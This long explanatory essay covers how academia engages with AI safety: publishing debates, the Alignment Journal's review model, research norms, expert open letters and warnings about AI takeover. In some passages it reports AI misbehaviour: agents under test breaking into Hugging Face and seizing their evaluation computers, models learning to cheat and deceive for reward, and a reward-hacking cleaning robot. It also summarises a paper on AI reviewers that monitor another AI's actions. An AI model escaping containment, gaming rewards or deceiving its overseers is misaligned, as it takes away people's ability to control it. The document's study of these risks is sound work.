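David Krueger, an AI professor at Montreal, made the case for academic publishing in a short 2023 LessWrong post that condensed several conversations with alignment researchers outside academia into one. He had told them to write up their work properly and try to publish it at machine learning conferences. They answered that this was a lot of work and unnecessary, because the people they wanted to reach already worked with them. Krueger replied that people they had never met might have valuable expertise, and that machine learning researchers were taking the risks more seriously as AI improved.

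They accepted this but said that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers. Krueger suggested that they learn, or hire someone who knew how. They said that they were too busy and that nobody wanted to do it. He concluded that they had an incentive problem, and that funders should pay them only if they produced work legible to academics.

Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that not publishing is "a really good way to create a moat around your research". Anyone who wants to work on the topic has to talk to the people who started it, he argued, and no more skilled outsider turns up to refute or outdo them. Several readers found this implausible because anyone can open a forum post, while many journals charge for access. One argued that forum authors were actually more exposed, since an academic could take their ideas and get the credit. The same reader had a more mundane explanation: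 formatting a paper and dealing with reviewers is boring, and people exaggerate how burdensome boring tasks are. Krueger replied that he was describing the effect of the behaviour and wasn't accusing anyone of planning it.

The most substantial reply came from an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience and had published nothing peer-reviewed in two years of full-time work. He thought that publishing at machine learning conferences would halve the time some people had for research and for writing to fellow specialists, or do worse if it changed what they chose to study. He compared these people to climate modellers, who he said should spend most of their time talking to each other in their own jargon. He expected academics who cared about AI risk, including Krueger, to keep explaining the work to everyone else. He also believed that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than would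 have if he had put the same time into journal articles. Authors whose papers he had read closely sometimes told him that he might be the first to do so, apart from their collaborators and the referees.

Krueger's defenders answered that this man was unusually energetic about contacting strangers and had a doctorate. They said a newcomer without one would struggle to be taken seriously without papers. They also thought that forum authors often overrated their progress because they had no academic reviewers, who would quickly have shown them that someone had done the work before or that the argument had gaps. Two sympathetic outsiders complained that the community was isolated. One had watched LessWrong users apply the mathematics of complex systems to language models as though nobody had thought of it before.

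Neither side of this exchange had data, and the best evidence each offered was personal experience. The neuroscience example shows that a persistent person can reach academics without papers, but it is weak evidence about the typical forum author. Opinion moved towards Krueger's view. About two years later, one of his supporters reported a significant shift towards academic publishing, and the critic of the moat theory wrote that more people in the community should be publishing. He said the plan had been to do the research first and communicate it when the time was right, but that they were now out of time.

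### Whether researchers publish too little

One of Krueger's supporters put the case in economic terms. A freely available paper is a public good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others and its producer can't easily keep it to themselves. The author does the work but readers get most of the benefit, so authors who consider only their own interests will publish too little. On this view, a paper that isn't worth the trouble for its author may still be worth publishing for the sake of the field.

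The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but the research that the paper would displace is also a public good. Suppose that turning a forum post into a conference paper takes 150 hours, earns the author a reputation they value at 50 hours, and saves other researchers 400 hours of rediscovering the result (all invented figures). The author loses 100 hours by publishing, while the field, including the author, gains 300. If the author could instead spend the 150 hours on new research that saves others 600, the field is better off without the paper. Krueger's side has to show that the rewriting would help others more than the next piece of research, which doesn't follow from the paper being a public good.

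Researchers' incentives also depend on who pays them. Professors and doctoral students need papers to get jobs and grants, so they have reason to publish too much. The neuroscience researcher mentioned results such as splitting one finding into several papers and overstating its importance. Researchers who live on grants from AI safety donors gain less from a conference acceptance, because the donors read the forums. If anyone publishes too little, it is probably these researchers, and Krueger's proposal was aimed at them.

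The best sign that safety researchers lose something by not publishing at conferences comes from *You should go to ML conferences*. The post reports an impression that mainstream machine learning was one to five years behind the safety community on conceptual questions and rediscovered its topics while almost never citing it. Some researchers probably found it convenient to call their topic new, but many seemed not to know that the earlier work existed. The post doesn't establish that conference papers would have prevented this, since researchers overlook many of those too. It also describes some value in the duplication, because people who reach an idea without reading the forums help show whether it is good or merely popular there.

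Peer review may be in shorter supply than papers, because authors get lasting credit for a paper while reviewers get hardly any for days of careful reading. Herzog argues that there is far too much to read, so readers need help choosing at least as much as they need access. She speculates that the problem is worst in large fields without clear boundaries. AI safety may not be a large field, but its researchers disagree about its boundaries.

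### The Alignment Journal

Managing editors Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay set up the Alignment Journal to provide more and better peer review. They chose a journal over a conference so they could publish continuously instead of once a year and recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines as well as from the submitting authors.

Alignment Journal pays its reviewers. An early plan set out a possible rate of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with another $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline. A satisfactory review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one delivered two weeks early would earn $1,200, and the reviewer could earn $300 more for writing a public summary. The organisers expected to spend about $3,000 on reviewing each paper, which they thought reasonable because a typical American research paper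 costs between $50,000 and $200,000 to produce.

They had already offered reviewers smaller sums, up to $500 each, for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. The first reports came promptly, but reviewers were slow to respond after the conference, when they had no pressing deadline. It is hard to tell from this how much the payments sped up the first reports. The organisers also foresaw that reviewers might suspect editors of paying more for favourable verdicts, that editors might reward their friends, and that other academics might see the fees as one more way to pocket philanthropic money. Some of the people best qualified to review, such as staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, can't accept the fee, though they may be able to direct it to a charity.

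Reviewers remain anonymous while they discuss a paper with its authors. If the editors accept it, the journal publishes the reviewers' names by default, which gives reviewers a reason to be careful about what they recommend. This does less to discourage unfair rejections, since nobody learns who recommended them, and the organisers acknowledge that a reviewer could still block a good paper anonymously. The journal also lists the papers it is reviewing and invites any researcher to volunteer as a reviewer. Readers can therefore work out which papers it later rejected, which may deter some authors from submitting.

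Each accepted paper appears with a second abstract, written by one of the reviewers, which the editors were calling a review summary by the time submissions opened. It explains what the paper contributes, what its weaknesses are and who would benefit from reading it. The instructions for the ODYSSEY trial told reviewers to describe specific deficiencies and avoid an overall verdict. One reviewer told readers something they could not have learned from the paper's acceptance alone, that its theorem about very wide neural networks was "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though still useful.

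Authors don't have to agree with the reviewer's abstract, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't accept it. This might tempt editors to soften the criticism to keep a good paper, although the ODYSSEY organisers saw very little conflict. The abstracts could help a legislator's adviser more than knowing only that a paper was accepted, because someone other than the author describes the paper's limits. However, the abstracts are written for researchers, and the organisers have said that popular coverage isn't one of their goals.

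Alignment Journal says it is developing a system to find serious mistakes that an editor can quickly confirm before a paper goes to reviewers. At first only the editor will see the results. If the system proves accurate, it may later return flawed papers directly to their authors, who could resubmit after considering the criticism. Editors will look more closely at papers that software flags for plagiarism or AI-written text, but a flag won't be grounds for rejection. The organisers plan to let authors and reviewers use AI freely, whereas ICML in 2026 let some reviewers use it only for limited purposes and barred others from using it at all. The organisers may also commission an AI report on each paper, for about $30 each, and show it to reviewers only after they have written their own, so that it doesn't influence them.

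A trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, suggests that such reports are useful but limited. The organisers gave each of 22,977 submissions one AI review, without a score, for less than $1 a paper. Survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures of quality, particularly on finding technical errors. But 49.4% of reviewers said the AI had missed things a human would catch, and only 13.8% said it had changed their assessment. The AI was weak at judging novelty and significance, which matter a great deal to a journal seeking important ideas.

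Before submitting to the journal, authors must post their paper, with their names on it, on arXiv or one of four other preprint servers. Readers can therefore see the work before the journal reviews and certifies it. However, reviewers can easily find out who wrote a paper, whereas NeurIPS hides authors' names, and an author's reputation may influence them. ArXiv's monthly cap also affects the journal's authors.

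Eight senior editors have authority over the journal's scholarly decisions. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Andrew Saxe of University College London, Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind, Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate, and Kulveit, who led the COVID-19 forecasting project at Bostrom's institute. The editors usually recruit an action editor to manage the review of each paper. Seven advisers, including Christiano and the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, offer strategic advice but don't normally handle papers, so their involvement is evidence that they support the project but not that they have checked its papers.

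The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added a smaller amount, and NTT Research provided in-kind support. The journal is legally part of Principles of Intelligence, a nonprofit that also runs a research fellowship, but expects to become independent. For now, AI safety donors are paying for the review of AI safety research, so critics could call the journal insular however good its editors are.

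### Claims that outlast a model

The editors accept papers that meet three criteria. The claims must be correct, with caveats stated as prominently as they deserve, in the abstract if necessary. The paper must improve people's understanding of intelligent systems, so a better benchmark score isn't enough. It must also be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now, not just useful to someone eventually.

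The journal's rule about scope shapes it more than any of these. A paper's main claim must remain significant after "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Theorems, proofs that a safety method cannot work, and conceptual arguments precise enough to be shown wrong all qualify. Experiments are welcome if they test such a claim.

One paper under review at the Alignment Journal in October 2026 is about a person who relies on a panel of AI reviewers to approve or block another AI's actions, although none of the reviewers fully shares the person's goals. Each reviewer approves an action if it serves that reviewer's own goals better than a safe default would. Suppose the person cares about security and speed, one reviewer cares only about security, and another cares only about speed. If both approve an action, it is both faster and more secure than the default, so the person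 benefits.

Suppose the person lets an action through despite one objection. The guarantee then fails, because the speed reviewer alone can approve something reckless. With two reviewers of each kind it holds again, since at least one of each must still have approved. In general, ignoring up to *k* objections is safe if, whichever *k* reviewers are removed, the person's goals are still a weighted sum of the remaining reviewers' goals, with no negative weights. The full condition, which the paper proves is both necessary and sufficient, also allows an extra term that no possible action can make negative. The paper also reports experiments with existing AI models, but the theorem's usefulness doesn't depend on those models.

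By contrast, a finding that one company's chatbot misled users in 12% of tests (an invented example) is much less interesting once the company replaces the chatbot. The editors decline such papers without review unless the work also makes a theoretical or conceptual advance. They treat several other common kinds of work the same way, including new benchmarks and datasets, attacks and defences that don't engage with theory, reports of findings inside a particular network, and surveys without deep synthesis. For now, they are also unlikely to review work on the governance or social effects of AI. They want rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced systems if the studies support a more lasting claim.

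The rule suits a field where the models researchers study go out of date within months, and it makes room for theoretical work that conferences focused on performance undervalue. But it also excludes much of the evidence governments ask for, such as tests of whether a particular model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The journal has little room for very speculative philosophy either. When a LessWrong user who considered such philosophy the most important kind of alignment research asked whether the journal would accept it, an organiser replied that even a slight appearance of softness could harm a new journal.

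*The Alignment Journal* opened submissions to everyone in October 2026, as its editors had planned, and announced the change on 22 October (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). Until then, authors could submit only by invitation. At the time of the announcement, the journal's home page listed no accepted papers and four under review, for which it had found three of the nine reviewers it wanted. Whether outsiders give weight to its decisions will depend on the papers it publishes.

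### Stricter rules for authors

Paying and naming reviewers does not by itself get anyone to repeat the experiments. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026), Navaie argues that safety research needs a stricter standard because it makes a different kind of claim. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, and for that a 99.9% success rate is excellent. Safety researchers often have to show that a system will not do something even when someone is trying to make it, and the remaining 0.1% of cases may include a catastrophic failure.

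Navaie proposes a code of eight principles whose demands grow with what depends on the claim:

| Kind of claim | The least an author would have to do |
|---|---|
| Early conceptual work | Label conjectures as conjectures, list the main uncertainties and declare conflicts of interest |
| Experimental results meant to guide other research | Write down the analysis plan in advance, report failures and null results, and release what others need to repeat the work |
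| A claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive behaviour | Have an independent team replicate the result or try to break it, publish a report of the attacks, and audit the uncertainties |
| A claim used to justify releasing a system or making a policy | Follow all eight principles, unless a committee has documented why some information is too dangerous to share |

Authors could redact sensitive material, show it only to vetted outsiders, or delay its release. A committee with at least one member independent of the study would have to record who might misuse the material and how, and set a date or condition for reconsidering the decision. Its members would sign a public notice of the restriction. The aim is to let others check and contest a safety claim, which is more modest than certifying that a system is safe.

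Navaie examined ten alignment papers to find out how far current practice falls short. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. The method would also miss most replications, because other teams usually attempt them after publication, too late for the paper to cite them.

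A second exercise scored eight influential papers against the code. Navaie concludes that independent verification was nearly absent there too, but three of the four kinds of research examined received partial credit for it in the reported scores. The code also defines its eighth principle inconsistently, so an author trying to comply would not know which version to follow. In one place the principle is "epistemic hygiene", which covers habits such as separating speculation from fact. In another it is "decision relevance", which means spelling out what a result implies for people making decisions.

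The larger obstacle is that a laboratory adopting the code alone would pay for hostile replications while its competitors moved faster. Navaie therefore looks to institutions that can impose the cost on every laboratory. Conferences and journals could require replication packages and reports of attempted attacks before accepting papers that make the more consequential claims. Funders could reserve 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for teams that want to refute prominent results.

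The Alignment Journal strongly encourages authors to share their code and data but doesn't require it. Reviewers will consider how easily others could reproduce the work. Before the launch, its organisers said they did not yet plan to publish replications of experiments, but the editors have since said they want refutations. A team that checks a well-known safety result may therefore have a better chance of publishing there if the result turns out to be wrong.

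## Senior scientists as public voices

Most officials cannot wait for independent replication, so many listen to a scientist whose name they already know. Well-known scientists attract attention, get a hearing from people in power, and protect junior researchers who fear looking foolish if they raise the subject alone, though they seldom supply new arguments. The Canadian journalist Paul Wells wrote in *Driverless* (2026) that he had been reading about the dangers of AI "distractedly" until talks by two leading experts in Toronto made those dangers feel "more real and urgent".

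### Open letters from 2015 to 2023

The open letter that followed the 2015 Puerto Rico conference called only for more research, so researchers with very different views could sign it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. The letter had little to do with Musk's pledge, since he had attended the conference, but other donors could point to mainstream researchers who had agreed the research was needed.

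In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a more demanding letter, which called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Bengio and Russell signed, as did more than 30,000 others over the following months, but no major laboratory paused. Hinton, who then worked for Google, did not sign. He later told the New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had resigned.

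The newspaper reported Hinton's resignation from Google on 1 May. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Giving up a job to speak is a stronger sign of sincerity than signing a letter, though Hinton was 75 and also told the BBC it was time to retire.

Four weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff verified the signatories by email or personal contact. They included Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Norvig, as well as professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also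 signed, but no leader of Meta did.

The sentence contains no forecast, mechanism or policy, and fewer people would probably have signed it if it had. Someone who expected AI systems to seize power could sign it, and so could someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus.

The organisers put the scientists first, with a headline that began "Top AI Scientists Warn" and an opening sentence that named Hinton and Bengio before Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Some editors emphasised the executives instead. DW published *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), and the Los Angeles Times ran *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) beneath a photograph of Altman.

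The statement's preamble acknowledged that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. In their LessWrong announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction* (2023), the organisers said they hoped to bring these risks "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that people can express without losing respect. A doctoral student could now cite Hinton instead of defending the idea alone. This support from senior scientists probably helped, but ChatGPT also changed minds in those months, and impressions such as Hobbhahn's don't show how much each contributed.

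### What officials and the public did next

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023 and proposed an international panel on AI like the one that assesses climate research. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it in a speech that October, where he also announced the AI Safety Institute and proposed an international expert report on the state of AI science. The report was later published, and the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, funds university researchers through the Alignment Project.

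This is the clearest trace of an expert statement in government policy, but it doesn't prove the statement caused the policy. Sunak's government had committed £100 million to an AI taskforce in April 2023, and he had met the heads of the three leading laboratories the week before the statement appeared. The scientists' names probably made it easier for him to justify a policy he already favoured.

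Hinton and Bengio publicly supported SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor known for her work on computer vision, opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked Li and other academics to advise him on a better approach. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its text refers to the advisers' recommendations, so the law rests partly on the authority of academics, but ones Newsom chose after rejecting the advice of Hinton and Bengio.

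It is harder to tell whether the warnings changed public opinion. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement fell between the two polls, but millions of people also first used ChatGPT in that period. A majority may not have needed persuading, since the Center for AI Safety's press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans already believed that AI threatened humanity's future.

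In experiments, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms such as bias. This is evidence against the common objection that talk of extinction distracts people from those harms. However, the experiments did not test the effect of a famous scientist's name.

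Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) pooled 43 experiments in which researchers told people that scientists agreed about climate change, genetically modified food or vaccines. The message substantially raised people's estimates of how much scientists agreed, by about half a standard deviation, but it changed their own beliefs about the facts by only about an eighth of a standard deviation. A warning from some scientists about extinction from AI would probably change beliefs even less, because scientists don't agree about that risk as they largely do about the subjects in these experiments.

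### The International AI Safety Report

Sunak's proposed report became the International AI Safety Report. Governments backed it at the summit he hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Britain appointed Bengio as chair. The first full edition, published in January 2025, had 96 contributors. Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, nominated its advisory panel. The independent experts who wrote the report had final control over the text, and the British government provided the secretariat. A second edition, with more than 100 contributors, came out in February 2026.

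Governments chose the panel for the International AI Safety Report, so a government that doubted the danger could nominate a sceptic, whereas organisers of open letters choose whom to ask. The report recommends no policies, and its contributors did not have to agree on a single estimate. Where they disagreed, the writers described the range of opinion. The first edition recorded that some experts thought loss of control over AI implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. Bengio acknowledged in his foreword that the contributors still disagreed on questions "minor and major".

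Ministers who read the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, learn that experts really do disagree about the risk of losing control of AI, which they couldn't learn from a list of signatures. But they can't act on a range of opinion from "implausible to likely" without the evidence behind each view. The report summarises that evidence, with references, at a length that few ministers have time to read. Because the field changes too quickly for an annual report to keep up, Bengio's team also published two short updates in the autumn of 2025.

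The governments with the most influence over AI have not all been receptive. Bengio's team prepared the first edition of the International AI Safety Report for the Paris summit in February 2025. At the summit, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States had backed the first edition but did not back the second.

### From a proposed ban to the Dublin meeting

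In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another short statement, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, along with people as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. More than 100,000 people eventually signed. The three laboratory chiefs who had signed in 2023 did not sign this one. The ban would have stopped their companies from pursuing their stated aim. More than a year later, no major government had imposed such a ban.

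Hinton also lends his name to other speakers. In 2024 he co-founded the Hinton Lectures, annual public talks in Toronto, with the Global Risk Institute and the AI Safety Foundation (WhatsYourTech.ca, *Hinton Lectures warn of current and future risks from artificial intelligence*, 2025). The speaker in November 2026 was Paul Christiano, the former adviser to Open Philanthropy, who helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He opened by claiming that there is a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (80,000 Hours, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). By a takeover, he meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth and people could not stop them.

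Christiano told his audience that he had no quantitative model or similar past events from which to calculate the risk, so any number was a subjective opinion. His own numbers varied with the question. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported an estimate for the coming year alone. In the lecture he compared the risk to a coin flip if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

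On Wednesday 11 November, Hinton said he found Christiano's warning terrifying and would pass it on to a group of government leaders that Friday. He and Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, were the two outside guests at a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin. Christiano had led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, but the leaders had invited Hinton. In *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*, Burne (2026) reported Hinton's warning about what could happen if people cannot control AI.

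In his invitation, sent six days before the lectures began, European Council president António Costa cited the "rapid pace of AI development" (The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026)). Hinton's fame did not bring about the meeting. Costa's agenda for the session with Hinton included children's safety, democracy and market concentration, according to dnoticias.pt's *Líderes reúnem-se na próxima semana em Dublin para debater Inteligência Artificial* (2026), and much of it had little to do with AI takeover.

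The Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, told reporters that Hinton had argued strongly for global regulation while making clear that he was "a scientist, not a policy expert". Von der Leyen said Hinton had described the "enormous risks" of runaway AI, and that the leaders had discussed testing new models before anyone can use them, as regulators do with medicines (LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind* (2026)). Hinton's warning has had no visible effect on policy yet. The leaders expect to return to AI in 2027. The headline of Euronews' *Ukraine envoy row hijacks EU leaders’ first AI summit* (2026) suggests that a dispute over an envoy to Ukraine took much of the attention on the day.

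Hinton was repeating Christiano's estimate, but a listener could easily have thought that the two experts had independently reached the same short timeline. Hinton's own published figure, from December 2024, was a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within thirty years. He may well have had good reason to adopt Christiano's shorter timeline, but the leaders would have needed to know that the Nobel laureate they were hearing was repeating one other person's judgment of the timing.

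### When an appeal to authority is sound

People rely on experts constantly and are usually right to. Philosophers who study expert testimony, including Douglas Walton and Alvin Goldman, have listed what a layperson can check. The expert should be competent in the subject of the claim, not just a neighbouring one, and should not gain much from being believed. Most other experts should have independently reached the same view. The expert should also give reasons that others can examine.

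The signatories of the 2023 extinction statement were moderately well qualified to judge its two claims, that AI could cause human extinction and that preventing this should be a global priority. Hinton and Bengio, who signed it, know as much as anyone about how neural networks learn, which bears on the first claim. But the danger also depends on what governments, companies and criminals do with AI, and a career in machine learning gives no special insight into that. Specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology also signed, which strengthens the statement's comparison of AI with those risks, though they may not have known much about AI.

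The executives on the list are the obvious reason to question its independence. Critics suspected them of seeking publicity, or regulations that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. In most industries, an executive who admits that the product might kill everyone is speaking against the company's interest, but in AI the admission also advertises how powerful the product is. The list is still impressive without everyone who worked for an AI company. The University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026) has since announced a gift of US$700,000 to support Hinton's advocacy from Good Ventures, a foundation that has long funded AI safety work. Hinton had already held his views publicly for more than two years, so the gift can't explain them.

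The statement is weakest as evidence of agreement among peers. LeCun did not sign, so he disagreed with the two scientists who had shared the Turing Award with him (The Decoder's *Existential risk AI elite calls for global prioritization of AI risks*, 2023). Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere who once worked with Hinton at Google, appeared with him at a Toronto event and accepted that safety mattered but disputed the extent and nature of the risks (University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*). Professional forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, according to Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa* (2026), which retells a New York Times report. The list of signatories also doesn't show how many people declined to sign.

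The one-sentence statement gives no reasons. Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues explained their reasons a year later in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), where opponents could answer them point by point. Officials who had only the statement could reasonably infer that serious researchers believed in the danger and that investigating it was worth funding, but not how large the danger was.

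### Senior scientists who disagree

On the day of the statement, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks because it did not exist. He thought it was premature to discuss its safety before anyone had a basic design for a system as capable as a dog. He has also argued that language models do not understand the physical world and cannot plan, and that the desire to dominate comes from human evolution, not intelligence, so a more intelligent machine would not necessarily have it.

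Events have badly weakened the first part of this case. Christiano says AI produced more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than in the previous decade (BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026)). The point about domination still deserves an answer. Christiano argues that a system doesn't need a human-like craving for power to pose this threat. Developers train models to get high scores, the models sometimes learn to cheat and deceive to get them, and a system trying to protect its score could come to treat people as obstacles.

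Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make an argument that depends much less on AI being weak. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI's abilities may improve quickly but expect the effects to take decades, as they did with electricity. Hospitals, banks and power companies have to test a new tool, satisfy regulators and reorganise their work before they can rely on it. In the meantime, Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control through familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They want governments to make institutions more resilient, and they oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations because they think this would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

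A machine that proves hard theorems does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption, because people can use a proof without reorganising an institution such as a hospital. The dispute is about whether dangerous AI would have to wait for anyone to adopt it. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took over the computers running their own evaluation. Nobody had chosen to give them that access. Christiano considers the attack close to what a takeover attempt would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they already recommend better security, but the incident shows that slow adoption alone does not keep a system contained.

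In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. Christiano admits almost the same about his own estimates. He concludes that governments should act while the danger is still uncertain, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that uncertainty favors policies that will help whichever forecast proves right.

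Eminent scientists can misjudge AI even within their own field. In February 2026 the mathematician Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist with no ties to AI companies, called mathematics "quite 'safe'" and said he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea (The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026)). The surge of results that Christiano described came eight months later. An expert's competence and independence give less assurance when AI changes faster than the expert can revise an opinion.

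### Mathematicians for and against the AI industry

Winning the Fields Medal made Jacob Tsimerman a public voice on AI safety. He had planned to work on the subject at OpenAI, but soon changed his mind and founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute with Andrew Critch of Berkeley in September 2026, according to Jackson's interview *„Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit“* (2026). The nonprofit will cooperate with OpenAI and other laboratories. It will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco area for a semester to work with AI engineers and researchers, Hemmadi reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (2026). Coefficient Giving provided the first $10 million.

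Tsimerman won his medal for pure mathematics, and the machine learning professor Luca Ambrogioni compared OpenAI's original offer to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager" (BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (2026)). The medal is weak evidence that he can judge AI risk. But it can persuade other mathematicians to spend a semester on safety research, and the institute will be able to count how many of them continue afterwards.

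Tsimerman says developers ask a model to behave well, watch it for a while, and are more or less satisfied if it does. He would prefer controlled tests in which a model cannot take certain actions until other conditions are met, though he admits this is much easier said than done. He also wants government and international bodies to examine every new model before its release (Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026)).

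Other mathematicians have used their standing to challenge the companies. Hairer made his remark as he and ten colleagues launched First Proof, an independent test of AI. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, who started the project, objected that people with vested interests had done much of the earlier testing. The group chose ten problems that its members had solved but not published, encrypted the solutions, and gave AI companies eight days to solve the problems (Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026)). Because the solutions were unpublished, no model could have learned them in training.

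On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected that companies were treating famous problems as benchmarks, when mathematicians value a solution mainly for the understanding that comes with it. Alignment researchers would recognise the complaint. A company that tries to solve as many famous problems as possible can succeed by that measure but miss its purpose, much as a cleaning robot can earn its reward by covering its camera so that it sees no mess.

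The signatories have unusually strong authority on what mathematicians want from a proof, since more than a third of the 68 people who had ever won the medal signed. They are less independent, because AI may displace their profession. Part of their claim is a judgment about what mathematics is for, and people who mainly want to use the results may reasonably weigh it differently. The declaration did not slow the companies down, and the October surge in AI-produced mathematics began within a month.

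## How much safety research universities produce

Paper counts are the most direct evidence of whether universities have taken up AI safety, though they can mislead. Published counts for the years around 2019 range from nine papers a year to about 5,000. They cover different journals and conferences, but most of the gap comes from disagreement about what qualifies as safety research.

### Leech's estimate of 2020

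Members of the AI safety community often justified working on the problem by pointing out how few people did. 80,000 Hours put the number at fewer than 100 worldwide in 2017. Gavin Leech, a doctoral student, argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that such figures left out academics who worked on related topics, such as robustness, for other reasons. He thought their combined contribution was at least of the same order of magnitude as the community's.

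Leech started with the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, which he put at between 84,000 and 103,000. He then estimated how much of their work would help with advanced AI. Some academics study the safety of current systems, and part of that research should carry over to advanced ones. Others try to make AI more capable, but some of their work also makes current systems safer, and part of that should carry over too. In symbols:

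relevant share = (capabilities work × overlap with current safety × carry-over) + (current safety work × carry-over)

Finally, he assumed that a unit of this work achieved 80% less than a unit of research aimed directly at advanced AI, a deliberately harsh assumption. He also left out industry, other disciplines and the community's own university centres, such as Russell's at Berkeley.

This example uses invented percentages to show how the estimate works. Suppose 90,000 academics spend 90% of their effort on capabilities and 5% on current safety, 5% of the capabilities work also improves current safety, and 10% of all this safety work carries over. The relevant share of their effort is then 0.45% plus 0.5%, or 0.95%, which equals 855 full-time researchers, or 171 after the 80% discount. Leech's own headcounts of the community included 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since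 late 2018, 37 of whom he knew to be full-time, and about 110 researchers in a review of the 2019 literature.

| Discount on academic work (other inputs as in the example) | Equivalent number of dedicated researchers |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 770 |
| 80% (Leech's assumption) | about 170 |
| 95% | about 43 |
| 98% | about 17 |

The answer depends on the size of the discount, and most of Leech's critics thought it should be larger. Vojta Kovařík, who had commented on a draft, said that not knowing about the risk might make a researcher's work only 10% less useful, but that 98% less useful would not surprise him much. He saw this as a reason to get academics to work on the problem deliberately, which he thought could bring huge gains.

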